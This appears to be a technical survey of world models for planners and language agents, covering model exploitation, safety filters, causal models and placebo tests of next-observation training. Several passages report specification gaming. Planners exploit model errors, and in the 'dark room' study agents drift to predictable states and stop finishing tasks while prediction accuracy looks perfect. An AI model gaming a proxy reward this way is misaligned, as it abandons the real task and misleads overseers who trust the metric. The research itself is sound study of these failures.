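Planners tend to choose plans that the model overestimates, even if the model isn't optimistic on average. Suppose 100 plans are all worth exactly 0, and the model's estimate of each is off by a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate will be about 2.5 on average, so a planner that picks the plan with the highest estimate will get a plan worth about 2.5 less than predicted. With 1,000 plans, the average overestimate rises to about 3.2.

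In *model exploitation*, a planner or controller takes advantage of flaws in its learned model that don't exist in the real environment. Ha and Schmidhuber warned of this in *World Models* (2018) and made it harder by having the model predict a distribution of outcomes instead of a single one. In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021), a planner found a sequence of actions that let a humanoid robot float in midair in the learned model. That paper also found that using an *ensemble*, several models trained on the same task, wasn't enough to prevent exploitation.

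Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, give a precise definition. Let J(π) be the total reward that policy π earns in reality, and Ĵ(π) the total that the model predicts. The model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

They prove that when policies can vary continuously, the model will almost unavoidably rank some pair of policies in the wrong order. The only exceptions are when the model ranks every policy correctly, or when either the predicted or the real reward is the same for all policies. If a slight adjustment to a policy raises the predicted reward but lowers the real one, the policies before and after the adjustment are ranked in the wrong order. If no such adjustment exists for any policy, the two rankings agree everywhere. The result holds even if we consider only policies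 close to the best.

Many of these reversals may be too small to matter, so the paper also bounds their size. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let H be the effective planning horizon, roughly the number of future steps that count. Let δ be the model's largest error, over all states and actions, in the probability of any set of next states. Then in any reversed pair, reality and the model can't both prefer their own favourite by more than

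δH²

With δ = 0.001, the possible loss is 0.1 for a horizon of 10 steps and 10 for a horizon of 100. The maximum reward is 10 for the shorter horizon and 100 for the longer one, so the possible loss grows from 1% to 10% of the maximum.

This is reassuring only if δ is small. δ is a worst case, and it can be as high as 1 if a particular command never appears in the log. The paper's exact formula then guarantees little for plans longer than one step.

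Safety checks can also be exploited if they rely on the same model. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) studies *safety filters*, which replace a robot's proposed action when its predicted safety falls below a threshold. The filter learns to judge safety inside the world model, so if the model overestimates safety, the filter will too. Existing filters try to detect this from disagreement within an ensemble, but models trained on the same data can agree on a wrong prediction.

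In one test, Cao and Bansal used a simulated car whose world model had learned from 1,500 drives on normal ground. They then added a slippery patch that made the car go 1.5 times as fast. Ensemble disagreement stayed low, and the car hit an obstacle with each of the existing filters. Cao and Bansal's filter instead compares each prediction with what the robot observes next. It uses the recent errors to set a radius around the next predicted state, and judges the action by the least safe state within that radius. Prediction errors grew as soon as the car entered the patch, which widened the radius, and the filter steered the car away in time.

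They also prove a limit on the share of steps where the prediction error exceeds the radius, assuming that the new drive resembles those used for calibration. This doesn't limit the chance of an accident. The method also needs some visible errors before the harm occurs, which a slippery road produces but a migration that prints exactly the expected message doesn't.

### What a model leaves out

Some models omit details on purpose. Reconstructing every pixel or log line wastes capacity, so Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that a model need only give the right answers in the calculations a planner performs. The main calculation is the *Bellman update*, which values a state by adding the immediate reward to the value of what follows:

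Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ]

where r is the reward, v gives a value to each next state, and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Two models are *value-equivalent* for a set of policies π and a set of value functions v if they give the same result for every combination.

If the sets contain all policies and all value functions, only the true model qualifies. Arumugam and Van Roy explain in *Deciding What to Model* (2022) that more models qualify as the sets shrink. This is the method's advantage. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) reports that such models can outperform conventional ones of the same capacity because they leave out whatever is unrelated to the task.

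Like the earlier method that keeps only what influences the reward, this one could leave out the billing failure. Suppose v is 1 when the database is tidy and 0 otherwise. After the rename, a model that wrongly predicts "tidy, billing works" gives the same update as one that correctly predicts "tidy, billing broken". v is 1 for both predictions, so the two models are equivalent for this v. Adding a second function that is 1 only when billing works separates them, because it is 1 for the wrong prediction and 0 for the correct one. Developers can therefore include safety rules in the set of functions, but only the rules they think of before training.

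*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, makes the same distinction between having enough information for the task and enough for safety. It notes that two histories can predict the same reward but differ in something the agent needs to know to act safely.

Restricting the set of policies is also risky. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) examined MuZero, a game-playing system whose model predicts rewards and values without reconstructing what the player sees. The model evaluated policies poorly when they differed from those it had trained on. MuZero still plays well, partly because its own policy steers the search towards actions where the model is more accurate. A safety check that steers the planner towards unusual but cautious actions could therefore make it rely on the model where it is less accurate.

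In other cases the sensors never supply the relevant fact. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes two such gaps in robots. In the first, a robot can't tell from its observations whether it is already breaking a safety rule, so it doesn't steer away from danger. In the second, the robot can see a violation once it happens but has trouble predicting it, so it intervenes at the wrong time.

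### Judging a forecast by what an agent does with it

For models that predict text, similarity to the real text is a particularly poor measure of how much an error affects the agent's actions. If a model predicts a shopping page almost word for word but omits the one product the agent wants, the agent will act differently, whereas omitting ten irrelevant products changes more of the text but not what the agent does.

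Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond State Consistency*, train world models to avoid the first kind of mistake. They take a real transition and the action that came next in the log. A fixed language model, the *reference agent*, then gives the probability of that action twice, once after reading the real page and once after reading the predicted page. The world model's reward is

R = −| ℓ(next action, predicted page) − ℓ(next action, real page) |

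where ℓ is the average log-probability per token. The best possible reward is 0, when both pages make the logged action equally likely. The absolute value means that a page that makes the action too easy also counts as an error.

Pages without irrelevant products scored 0.76 on this measure, where 1 is best, and pages without the target product scored 0.10. A standard measure of word overlap wrongly rated the pages without the target product higher, at 0.96 compared with 0.80 for the pages without irrelevant products.

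The researchers first measured which of 200 shopping tasks each agent could complete on the real site. They then had the agent act inside the world model, replayed its actions on the real site, and checked what share of those tasks still succeeded. The new training raised that share from 35% to 48% for Qwen3-8B, a small agent, and from 76% to 84% for GPT-4o, but only from 73% to 74% for GPT-5. The usual measure, the share of single pages the world model predicted exactly, barely changed, from 79.1% to 79.2%, so it would not have shown the improvement.

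The clearest safety benefit was in detecting false success. In a text adventure game, a very weak agent appeared to succeed inside the ordinary world model on 85 of 200 tasks that it failed in the actual game. The new training reduced that number to 19.

The new training improved planning less. Looking ahead with the ordinary world model raised Qwen3-8B's success on the shopping tasks from 14.5% to 24%, and the new training added another 1.5 points, or three tasks out of 200. The researchers trained each version only once, so a difference that small could be chance.

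This measure also misses whatever the reference agent overlooks. If the agent would run the same next command whether or not billing was about to fail, a forecast that omits the failure still gets a perfect score. Consistent behaviour is therefore useful for checking whether a simulator is realistic for a particular agent, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent behaves safely.

### Lookahead through a program

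A planner can avoid accumulating errors if its model is a program that follows the rules exactly. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn written rules into such programs. They accepted a program only if it ran without errors and never broke stated conditions. In three small worlds, the accepted programs predicted all 24 test rollouts of 20 steps perfectly. A language model that predicted each next state directly from the same rules got none of them completely right.

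To see how this affects decisions, they used a toy model of a software team that can ship features, fix bugs or clean up its code. Shipping adds "debt" (messy code), and debt creates bugs. The score after 12 steps is the number of features shipped, minus the bugs, minus half the debt.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Three-step lookahead through the program | 7.5 |
| Three-step lookahead through the true rules | 7.5 |
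| Simple reactive rule, no lookahead | 5.0 |
| Random actions | 3.8 |
| Two-step lookahead through the language model | 0.0 |

Planning with the language model's predictions worked worse than acting at random. However, whenever the model's reply couldn't be parsed as a state, the software left the state unchanged. The score therefore reflects both wrong predictions and formatting errors, and the researchers couldn't separate the two. The language model was also slow, so the planner looked only two steps ahead.

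Other results from the same study suggest that formatting is only part of the explanation. When Schwoebel and colleagues trained conventional models on 10,000 transitions, planning through a small neural network scored −2.6 and through a linear model −7.4. They attribute these scores to the planner steering into states missing from the training data. In another test, a method that looked up the most similar past transition completed all eight rollouts on familiar behaviour perfectly, but got only 30% of a set of harder test cases right.

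The program's advantage depends on having the rules. When the language model had to infer them from logged transitions, its programs got 43% of the test cases right, and larger language models did no better. Even with written rules, accuracy fell from 100% for four interacting rules to 53% for eight and 15% for sixteen. A verified program can also be wrong, because verification covers only the stated conditions. If nobody wrote down that billing depends on the old column name, the program will always predict that the migration is safe.

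### A direct test of causal structure in a safe planner

In *Outcome-Aware Agents*, Madapathi (2026) tested whether a model with causal structure makes a planner safer. The planner, almost identical to the one outlined at the start, discards actions that look unsafe and defers if none remain.

The tests used seven random artificial systems, five with 10 variables and two with 20. Each variable's next value depended on a few others through a nonlinear function, plus some noise. The training data came from 10,000 steps in each system. At about half of the steps, the program set one randomly chosen variable to a random value. The data therefore had no confounders and covered single actions well, so an ordinary predictor could in principle learn their effects.

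For each system, a fixed rule chose a safety variable with many direct and indirect causes. An action was unsafe if it pushed this variable over a threshold within three steps. Another variable measured progress towards a goal. The planner chose among six candidate actions in each of 300 episodes. In a quarter of the episodes, all six were unsafe, so the right decision was to defer.

Some systems were harder than others, so Madapathi compared each planner with two reference planners. The *oracle* knew the true rules, and the *no-model* planner assumed that actions change nothing. If v is a planner's rate of safety violations, its normalised score is

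(v − v_oracle) / (v_no-model − v_oracle)

A score of 0 means a planner is as safe as the oracle, and a score of 1 means it is as unsafe as the no-model planner, which ignores consequences. For example, if the oracle causes violations in 10% of episodes and the no-model planner in 30%, a planner that causes them in 15% scores 0.25.

One of the four kinds of model was causal. It had a separate small network for each variable and learned which other variables to use as inputs to each network. An action replaced the network for the variable it set. The other three kinds were a single network that worked on a compressed state, a recurrent network in the style of Dreamer, and a small transformer, all of which treated the action as another input.

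The unstructured models might do badly only because they handle "setting a variable" incorrectly. Madapathi therefore also tested them with a wrapper that does this correctly. The wrapper had the model predict the next state without any action, overwrote the variables that the action set, and ran the model from there. The table gives scores without and with the wrapper.

| Model | 10 variables, one set | 10 variables, two set | 20 variables, one set |
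|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, using the observed variables | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Single network | 0.33 / 0.31 | 0.40 / 0.28 | 0.72 / 0.57 |
| Recurrent network | 0.49 / 0.38 | 0.48 / 0.36 | 0.77 / 0.53 |
| Transformer | 0.45 / 0.36 | 0.55 / 0.37 | 0.81 / 0.59 |
| Causal, using learned variables | 0.68 / 0.34 | 0.73 / 0.28 | 0.90 / 0.69 |

For actions that set one variable in the smaller systems, the causal model's lead over the best alternative (0.25 against 0.31) is within the noise, and it was safer in only 8 of 15 matched runs. The evidence is stronger for actions that set two variables at once, which never occurred in training. On these, the causal model scored 0.18 against 0.28 and was safer in 13 of 15 runs. A model with separate mechanisms can combine effects that it learned one at a time, which Pearl doubted reinforcement learning could do. In the larger systems, the causal model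 scored 0.41 against 0.53, but there were only two such systems, and it was safer than the closest alternative in just 4 of 6 runs.

The wrapper removed much of the other models' disadvantage. Developers who know which variables an action sets can therefore get part of the benefit of a causal model without using one.

Using learned variables instead of the observed ones made the causal model worse than all the alternatives. If an action sets observed variable 3, the model applies it to learned variable 3, but nothing in training makes the two match, since an encoder may mix or reorder the variables. The model can still learn to reproduce the results of familiar actions one step ahead, but its longer forecasts for new actions are wrong. The wrapper, which acts on the observed variables, halved the score from 0.68 to 0.34 in the smaller systems.

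The causal model on observed variables had a lower three-step prediction error than the unstructured models in all 396 comparisons, but lower error again didn't always make it safer. A variant with learned variables and no pressure to drop links, trained on extra counterfactual data, had a slightly higher error (0.010 against 0.009) but the best score for one-variable actions (0.20).

No planner came close to the oracle. Giving the causal model the true map of causes changed its score only from 0.25 to 0.24 in the smaller systems and from 0.41 to 0.34 in the larger ones, so most of the remaining errors had other sources. The models had to learn the strength and shape of each effect from noisy data, and small mistakes grew in forecasts that began from a noisy starting point. The planner also made no allowance for forecast error, so it accepted an action predicted to stay just below the threshold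 as readily as one predicted to stay far below it. A safety margin would probably help, but the study didn't test one.

An earlier version of the study claimed that the causal model reduced violations 36-fold compared with a transformer, from 18% to 0.5%. Madapathi reran the experiment, found two problems and withdrew the claim. The causal model had learned no causal links. Its graph differed from the true graph by eight links, which the earlier version treated as a sign of accuracy, but the true graph had only eight links and the model had missed them all.

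The task was also too easy, because the planner never had to predict an indirect effect. Each action directly set either the safety variable or the goal variable. The task was unfair to the transformer because the unsafe values were outside the range in the training data, and the transformer handled unfamiliar values badly. When Madapathi moved the unsafe values inside that range, the transformer's violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%.

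The corrected study still favours the causal model in some ways, because the artificial systems have the same form as the model and the actions have known targets. It also didn't test language agents.

### Causal models for language agents

Song and Cai tested language agents in systems of linked services. As described earlier, they showed that a hidden common cause gives a predictor of logged data an error that more data can't remove. They also show how this error spreads. In the linear case, the error that reaches a later service is the original error multiplied by a total effect T, the sum of the contributions from every causal path between the two services.

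Suppose a payment service affects shipping directly with strength 0.5 and through the stock system with strength 0.4. Then the total effect T is 0.9, and most of an error about payment carries over to shipping. If the second path has the opposite sign, T is 0.1 and the errors from the two paths nearly cancel. So two systems with the same hidden influence can pose very different risks.

A causal model doesn't have this error, but it makes its own mistakes in learning how each service works. By the theorem, it predicts better than the purely observational model when the error from the hidden cause, after spreading, is larger than the bound on the causal model's accumulated mistakes. The causal model also has to find all the real links. If each trial of a link has at least a 25% chance of revealing it, 22 trials per link are enough to find all 10 links with 95% probability. But the method accepts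 a link after a single successful trial, and this guarantee doesn't rule out false links.

In simulations, increasing the hidden cause's strength from 0 to 1 raised the observational model's squared error from 0.04 to 16.3, while the error of a model with the true causal structure stayed at 0.04.

The tests with language agents used household tasks in a text game (ALFWorld) and customer service for a shop and an airline (τ-bench). The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

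| World model | Household | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 38% | 18% |
| Predicts from past sequences | 37% | 33% | 33% |
| True causal structure supplied | 43% | 52% | 24% |
| Song and Cai's full method | 50% | 55% | 39% |

In two of the three settings, agents using the model that predicts from past sequences did worse than agents with no world model. Supplying the true causal structure didn't produce the best results. The full method also checks whether an action's prerequisites are met, revises actions with conflicting predicted effects, and compares each prediction with what happens. In a separate test on τ-bench, highlighting the current goal raised the success rate of agents with the true structure from 45% to 75%, so correct causal information was of limited use until the agent could easily apply it to the next decision.

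Song and Cai describe most of these agent results as diagnostic comparisons rather than precise rankings. The results also measure only whether the agent completed its task, so an agent that cancels the right order but breaks billing in the process would count as a success unless the benchmark checked for the damage.

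## Training language agents to predict the next observation

Most of the world models described so far were separate programs that a planner could query. Much recent work on language agents instead trains the agent itself to predict its next observation, in the hope that it will act better. Several groups report large gains. But when researchers trained agents on the wrong observations as a check, much of the gain often remained.

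### Four ways to train on predictions

The early-experience method described earlier trains the policy on prediction before training it on the expert's choices. Zhang and colleagues tested this on eight benchmarks with three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding prediction beat training on the expert's choices alone in every case, with the same number of training steps. In the household text game ALFWorld, success rose from 78–81% to 83–86%. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the gain ranged from 5 to 18 points. The gain was sometimes larger on tasks unlike those in training. One model's success on such tasks in ALFWorld rose from 63% to 78%.

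*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement world model learning (RWML), which rewards a model for accurately predicting the next observation. The model reads the history and an action that an agent has already taken, reasons about them, and writes the observation it expects. A second model converts the expected and true observations into vectors. The reward is 1 if their cosine similarity is above 0.8, and 0 otherwise. The learning algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of predictions for the same input and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. This training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate in ALFWorld from 13.0% to 32.6%, although the reward never depended on completing a task.

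PaW, the method in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, adds a second loss for predicting the next observation while the agent learns from task rewards. The record of each attempt at a task already includes what followed every action, so the method needs no extra data and adds about 2% to training time.

Observations contain text nobody could predict, such as product codes, and the usual loss trains the model hardest on such text. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, the usual loss, −log p, pushes the model towards that token with strength 1 − p. PaW instead uses the loss 1 − p, which pushes with strength p(1 − p). For a token with a probability of 1%, this reduces the strength from 0.99 to about 0.01. PaW also stops training on a token once its probability passes 20%, and reduces the weight of the whole loss as the agent gets better at the task.

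With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, PaW raised success from 70.0% to 77.9% in ALFWorld and from 60.6% to 68.6% in WebShop. Larger models mostly gained less, and a 7-billion-parameter model gained 3 and 4 points. The largest gain was in WebShop, where a 3-billion-parameter Llama model went from 4% to 62%. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, that model hardly ever bought the right product, so it had almost no successes to learn from.

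*Qwen-AgentWorld* applies the idea on a much larger scale, with world models trained on more than 10 million recorded interactions. To test prediction as a warm-up for agent tasks, the Qwen team used reinforcement learning to train a 35-billion-parameter model to predict single observations, without calling any tools. They then tested it as an agent, with no further training. Its scores rose on all seven benchmarks. For example, they rose from 33.3% to 39.6% on terminal tasks, from 64.5% to 67.9% on one set of software bugs, and from 53.6% to 64.9% on a set of everyday computer tasks that the prediction training hadn't covered.

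The predictions that the model wrote in its reasoning about what would happen next also became more accurate, with 78.3% correct, up from 69.9%. In one task, a mail server rejected messages to a mailing list because it didn't recognize the recipient. Before the training, the model predicted that changing the routing rules would be enough, and kept trying new rules until time ran out. After the training, it predicted that the server would check the recipient before the routing, so it added the list to the table of known recipients, which worked.

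This looks like what next-state prediction is supposed to teach, but one case can't show that better forecasts caused the higher scores. The main comparison was with the same model before the extra training, which also gave it practice in reasoning at length about code and tools. In a related experiment, training on terminal data alone improved predictions in three other areas within the first ten training steps. The Qwen team attribute this to general knowledge of how environments respond to actions. The quick improvement could also mean that training drew out knowledge the model already had.

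Zhang and colleagues' comparisons rule out some simpler explanations. In one, they trained a model on its own explanations of the expert's actions, written without seeing where other actions would have led. Success in WebShop fell from 47% to 25%, whereas training on real outcomes raised it to 59%, so plausible extra text doesn't always help. This comparison doesn't show whether the gain depends on matching each outcome to the action that produced it. The most direct test is to train on mismatched targets, meaning real observations taken from other transitions. Of these four lines of work, only PaW reports a placebo of this kind.

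### Training on the wrong observations

Che and colleagues ran this test on RWML's procedure, using a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. One version trained on the true next observations. Another trained on observations shuffled across the training data, so it might learn to expect a description of a fridge after opening a drawer. A third got a reward of 0 or 1 by coin flip. All versions used the same prompts, number of training steps and other settings.

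They then had the agents play ALFWorld 64 times per task, with and without a list of the currently possible actions. *Pass@1* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over tasks. *Pass@64* is the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in 64 attempts. An agent with a 5% chance of solving each task on each attempt has a pass@1 of 5% but a pass@64 of about 96%, while an agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the others scores 50% on both.

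| Training | Prediction accuracy | Pass@1, with list | Pass@64, with list | Pass@1, no list | Pass@64, no list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% | 9.0% | 52.9% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% | 14.5% | 70.8% |
| Coin-flip rewards | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% | 14.3% | 74.1% |

With the list, training on mismatched observations made the agent much worse at prediction but preserved 89% of the gain in pass@1. Training on coin flips preserved 73%. Without the list, the agent trained on true observations did worse than the agents trained on mismatched observations and coin flips.

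The same pattern appeared in ScienceWorld, a text game about elementary science. True observations raised prediction accuracy from 37% to 72%, and mismatched ones lowered it to 10%. Yet pass@1 stayed below 2% for every agent, and pass@64 was 11.5% with true observations, 14.5% with mismatched ones and 16% with coin flips. The result also held in ALFWorld when Che and colleagues replaced the reward with a method in which the model learns from a copy of itself that has seen the answer. Pass@1 was then 29.3% with true observations and 26.7% with mismatched ones.

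True observations kept an advantage of about three points in pass@1 when the agent had a list to choose from. Pass@1 matters most for safety because an agent working on a live database doesn't get 64 attempts. But the study's confidence intervals cover variation between tasks, not between training runs. In similar experiments, two runs that differ only in their random seed can easily end up several points apart, so the three-point advantage may be due to chance.

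### What the training changed

Much of the improvement may come from learning to issue valid commands. Even with a list of possible actions, the untrained agent carried out no action on 63% of its steps, often because its command was malformed or impossible at that moment. That figure fell to 14% after training with mismatched observations and to 19% in the other two cases. The prediction exercise asks the model to reason first and then answer between a pair of tags, which is also the format for acting. Practice with that format could help regardless of the answer's content.

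The agents also reasoned differently. The untrained agent spent 25% of its steps repeating a cycle of actions and observations it had just completed, compared with 2–3% for the trained agents. Che and colleagues used a language model to label samples of the reasoning. With the list, the untrained agent proposed an action and then changed its mind on 6% of steps, and compared several candidate actions on 8%. Both figures were about 12% after training on true observations and 12–13% after training on coin flips. The labels are rough, as the researchers confirmed 40 of the 60 supposed changes of mind they checked.

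To compare the agents directly, they put them at the same 710 decision points. The agent trained on true observations favoured the true next observation over a mismatched one far more strongly than the agent trained on mismatched observations did, by a factor of about 10,000 in relative probability. After reasoning, however, the two agents chose similar actions. In one game, an agent trained on mismatched observations wrote that heating an apple in the microwave wouldn't work, then did it anyway and completed the task. (Placebo tests at decision time, which change the forecast an agent reads before it acts, address this gap between forecast and action more directly.)

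It's odd that coin-flip rewards help at all, since on average they favour no response over any other. Training in all three cases included a small bonus for varied output, which may be the cause. The bonus would push the model in a consistent direction even when the rewards were random, and might explain why coin flips raised pass@64 so much.

Che and colleagues also trained a model with the real scores shuffled at random within each group of predictions. Like coin flips, shuffled scores carry no information about which prediction is better, yet pass@64 was only 72%, compared with 87% for coin flips. The difference may come from how often the model learns anything. GRPO compares scores within a group, so the model learns nothing from a group whose scores are identical. Real scores are often identical because some observations are easy to predict and others nearly impossible, whereas eight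 coin flips all match less than 1% of the time.

Coin flips also slightly helped a model that reads screenshots of websites. On VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks, its pass@64 rose from 34.8% to 39.8%, or 10 more tasks out of 201, and its pass@1 rose by about one percentage point.

### How a tiny prediction reward takes over

RWML trains on transitions that another agent has already recorded. An agent can instead be rewarded for correct predictions while it works. Wang (2026) studied this method in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, using 74 training runs with models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and recorded the expected results before the runs finished. When the prediction reward went through GRPO's standard calculation, the agents learned to predict perfectly and stopped completing tasks.

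At each step, the agent predicted a few features of the next observation, such as its location and whether any objects would be visible. A program scored the prediction from 0 to 1, and the agent received a reward of λ = 0.1 times the change in this score since the previous step. Over an attempt, these rewards added up to 0.1 times the difference between the last score and the first, so their total could never exceed 0.1, compared with 10 for completing the task.

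The problem lies in how GRPO compares attempts. It runs a group of attempts at the same task and gives each one an *advantage*, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages what the agent did:

advantage of attempt i = (Rᵢ − R̄) / σ_R

Here Rᵢ is the attempt's total reward, R̄ is the group's average and σ_R is its standard deviation. Suppose four attempts all fail, and their prediction rewards are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08. The average is 0.05 and the standard deviation is about 0.022, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. These are as large as the advantages that separate success from failure in other groups. If the fourth attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been 1.73, and the other three would have had advantages between −0.59 and −0.57, so their differences in prediction would hardly have mattered.

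Making λ smaller doesn't help. When every attempt fails, Rᵢ = C + λsᵢ, where C is the score for failing and sᵢ is the attempt's prediction total before scaling. The average is then C + λs̄ and the standard deviation is λσ_s, so

advantage = λ(sᵢ − s̄) / (λσ_s) = (sᵢ − s̄) / σ_s

and λ cancels. (This is exact only if nothing else varies within the group. The agents also paid a small penalty for invalid actions, so λ cancels only when prediction accounts for most of the variation.) The runs with λ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 all ended at 0–1% success.

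Wang's software calculates advantages across the individual steps of all four attempts, up to 200 values in total. This can make a single step stand out even more, and advantages in failed groups reached 5 to 9.

This problem reinforces itself. The agent often fails early in training, so many groups contain only failures, and in those groups training favours whatever makes the next observation easier to predict. The agent moves towards familiar situations, where it completes fewer tasks, so even more groups contain only failures. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 34% success after 25 updates, then declined, and from update 85 it completed no tasks. By the end it predicted every observation correctly but used all 50 steps of every game without finishing the task, so a developer who tracked only prediction accuracy would have thought the run was going well. The name "dark room" comes from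 an old puzzle about why a creature that wants to avoid surprises doesn't just sit in a dark room.

Several interventions support this explanation. When Wang subtracted the group average but didn't divide by the standard deviation, the agent didn't collapse and completed 53% of tasks. Keeping the division but discarding groups in which every attempt failed also prevented the collapse, and the agent completed 41% of tasks. Other learning algorithms that don't divide by a group's standard deviation also avoided the collapse. But removing the division after an agent had collapsed didn't help it recover.

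Removing the division stopped the prediction reward from harming training, but the reward still didn't help. Without the division, an agent trained with no prediction reward completed 58% of tasks, slightly more than the agent trained with it. In WebShop, adding the reward to standard GRPO again led to near-total failure, with a success rate of 1% compared with 60% for ordinary training.

Che and colleagues also divided by the group's standard deviation, but their agents didn't collapse, probably because their model predicted the results of recorded actions. It could raise its reward only by writing better predictions, whereas Wang's agents could also raise theirs by moving to states that were easy to predict.

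### Random words as a training target

Wang also trained the prediction with a separate loss instead of through the reward, much as PaW does. The agent learned from task rewards and was trained to write the correct description of the next observation. This raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average success rate over three runs from 44.1% to 59.5%.

The placebos did at least as well. In one, the agent learned to write a description that was correct for a different step. In another, it learned to fill in the same form with random words unrelated to the game. The table compares these results with those of the placebos in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, which gave the opposite result.

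| Extra training target | PaW, ALFWorld | PaW, WebShop | Wang, ALFWorld (one seed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 60.6% | 42.9% |
| True observation | 77.9% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| Observation from another step | 72.2% | 61.2% | 81.4% |
| Random text | 69.8% | 60.8% | 87.1% |

The placebo for another step also beat the true target with a second random seed, by 67.9% to 57.9%. Wang ruled out some simple explanations for the gain. Training twice on the same game data gave 48.6%, so extra computation alone doesn't explain it. Adding random noise to the updates didn't help either. The model apparently has to learn to write something new, but what it writes hardly matters. Wang concludes that the extra loss acts as a regulariser, meaning it improves learning by restraining how the model changes. How it does so is still unclear.

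The two studies disagree less than the table suggests, because they used different losses. Under PaW's loss, the push towards a token is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives that token. A random word might have a probability of one in 100,000, so the push is about 0.00001, whereas the usual loss in Wang's study pushes with a strength of nearly 1. PaW's random-text control was therefore close to no extra training, so it should match ordinary reinforcement learning, as it did. It doesn't test whether a strong push towards arbitrary text would help. PaW's shuffled observations are a better placebo because much of their wording is predictable. True observations gained 8 points in both ALFWorld and WebShop, while shuffled ones gained 2 in ALFWorld and less than 1 in WebShop. This is reasonable evidence that content mattered there, especially as the results are averages over three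 seeds.

The targets also differed, since PaW predicts the whole observation and Wang's agents filled in a short form. When PaW used the usual loss on whole observations, success fell to 68.5% in ALFWorld and 57.2% in WebShop, both below ordinary reinforcement learning. Predicting true observations can evidently hurt performance if the model is trained largely on details like product codes. Training length may matter too. Wang's runs used a quarter of the usual game data, so a method that only sped up learning could appear to produce a better agent.

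At 8 billion parameters, Wang's results became erratic. Of three runs with the true target at full weight, two ended at zero and one reached 85%. The run with shuffled targets reached 79%, and one of the failed runs succeeded when the weight of the true target was halved. True targets may be riskier than shuffled ones in larger models, but chance could also explain these results. If every run had a two-in-three chance of failing regardless of its target, the shuffled and half-weight runs would both succeed about 11% of the time.

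These controls cover a narrow range of agents. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters, most of the tests used ALFWorld, and many of Wang's results come from a single seed. The gain from Wang's true targets also fell from 15 points to 8 in rooms that the agents hadn't seen in training. Small models that struggle to issue valid commands can improve a lot with almost any practice. The model in *Qwen-AgentWorld* could already fix 64% of one set of software bugs, so better formatting is a less likely explanation for its gains. Training that model on shuffled observations would help show whether its gains depend on predicting the true ones.

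Some evidence also suggests that accurate prediction helps later learning. Che and colleagues cite a 2025 study of Rubik's cubes in which models trained to predict the cube's true state represented it more accurately. The models with more accurate representations then gained more from reinforcement learning. The cube is a favourable case for prediction because it has no irrelevant text and every detail of its state matters for solving it.

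### Predicting what matters for the decision

One reply to the placebo results is that agents have been learning to predict the wrong things. Most of a web page or terminal log is irrelevant to the next action, as the earlier work on decision-relevant error showed. In *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (Cai and colleagues, 2026), which Che and colleagues describe briefly, the agent states what it needs to know before acting, and the method builds training targets from the relevant transitions. Before a database migration, for example, an agent might ask whether any service still uses the old column name, and train on transitions that reveal the answer. Researchers could easily apply the mismatched test to this method by pairing each question with the answer to a different one and checking whether the agent still improves.

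A second reply is to reward the agent for reaching good predicted states, rather than for predicting accurately. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, do this with a method called WM-PPO. It builds on PPO, a standard learning algorithm that trains a *critic* alongside the policy. The critic estimates the probability that the agent will eventually succeed from a given state. At each step of training:

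1. The policy proposes four actions and carries out the first.
2. A separate world model predicts the next observation for each different action.
3. The critic estimates the chance of success from each predicted state.
4. Training makes the action with the best estimate more likely and the others less likely.

The average of the four estimates is also an extra training target for the critic. Since the critic is often wrong, the method goes back to some earlier states, tries a different action and plays on to the end. If the critic's preferences haven't recently led to better results, training gives them less weight. After training, the policy acts without the world model or the critic.

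In one ScienceWorld task, the agent had to focus on a non-living thing and then move it into a box. The game allows the agent to focus on the air, but air can't be moved into the box. The critics gave the predicted state after that choice a value of 0.03–0.34, compared with 0.54–0.80 for walking to the hallway. In 24 playthroughs from each choice, the agent never succeeded after focusing on the air and succeeded 19 times after going to the hallway. Safe planning requires the ability to identify mistakes that can't be undone, and the method did so here even though the game carried on as normal.

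WM-PPO raised success from 63.5% to 87.5% in ALFWorld and from 39.3% to 52.9% in ScienceWorld, averaged over three runs, with a similar amount of interaction. Part of the gain came from returning to earlier states and trying other actions. A control that also did this, but without using the predictions, reached 78.5% in ALFWorld and only 40.8% in ScienceWorld, so the predictions seem to matter more in the harder game. PaW, which the researchers trained once in each game under the same conditions, reached 85.4% in ALFWorld but 35.6% in ScienceWorld, below ordinary PPO.

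Gao and colleagues compared WM-PPO with many alternatives, though not with a world model trained on mismatched observations. Two of their other tests come close. In the first, a fixed ALFWorld agent chose among four proposed actions by using the critic's estimates:

| How the agent chose | Success |
|---|---|
| Most common of the four proposals | 56.9% |
| Critic's estimate, untrained world model | 61.7% |
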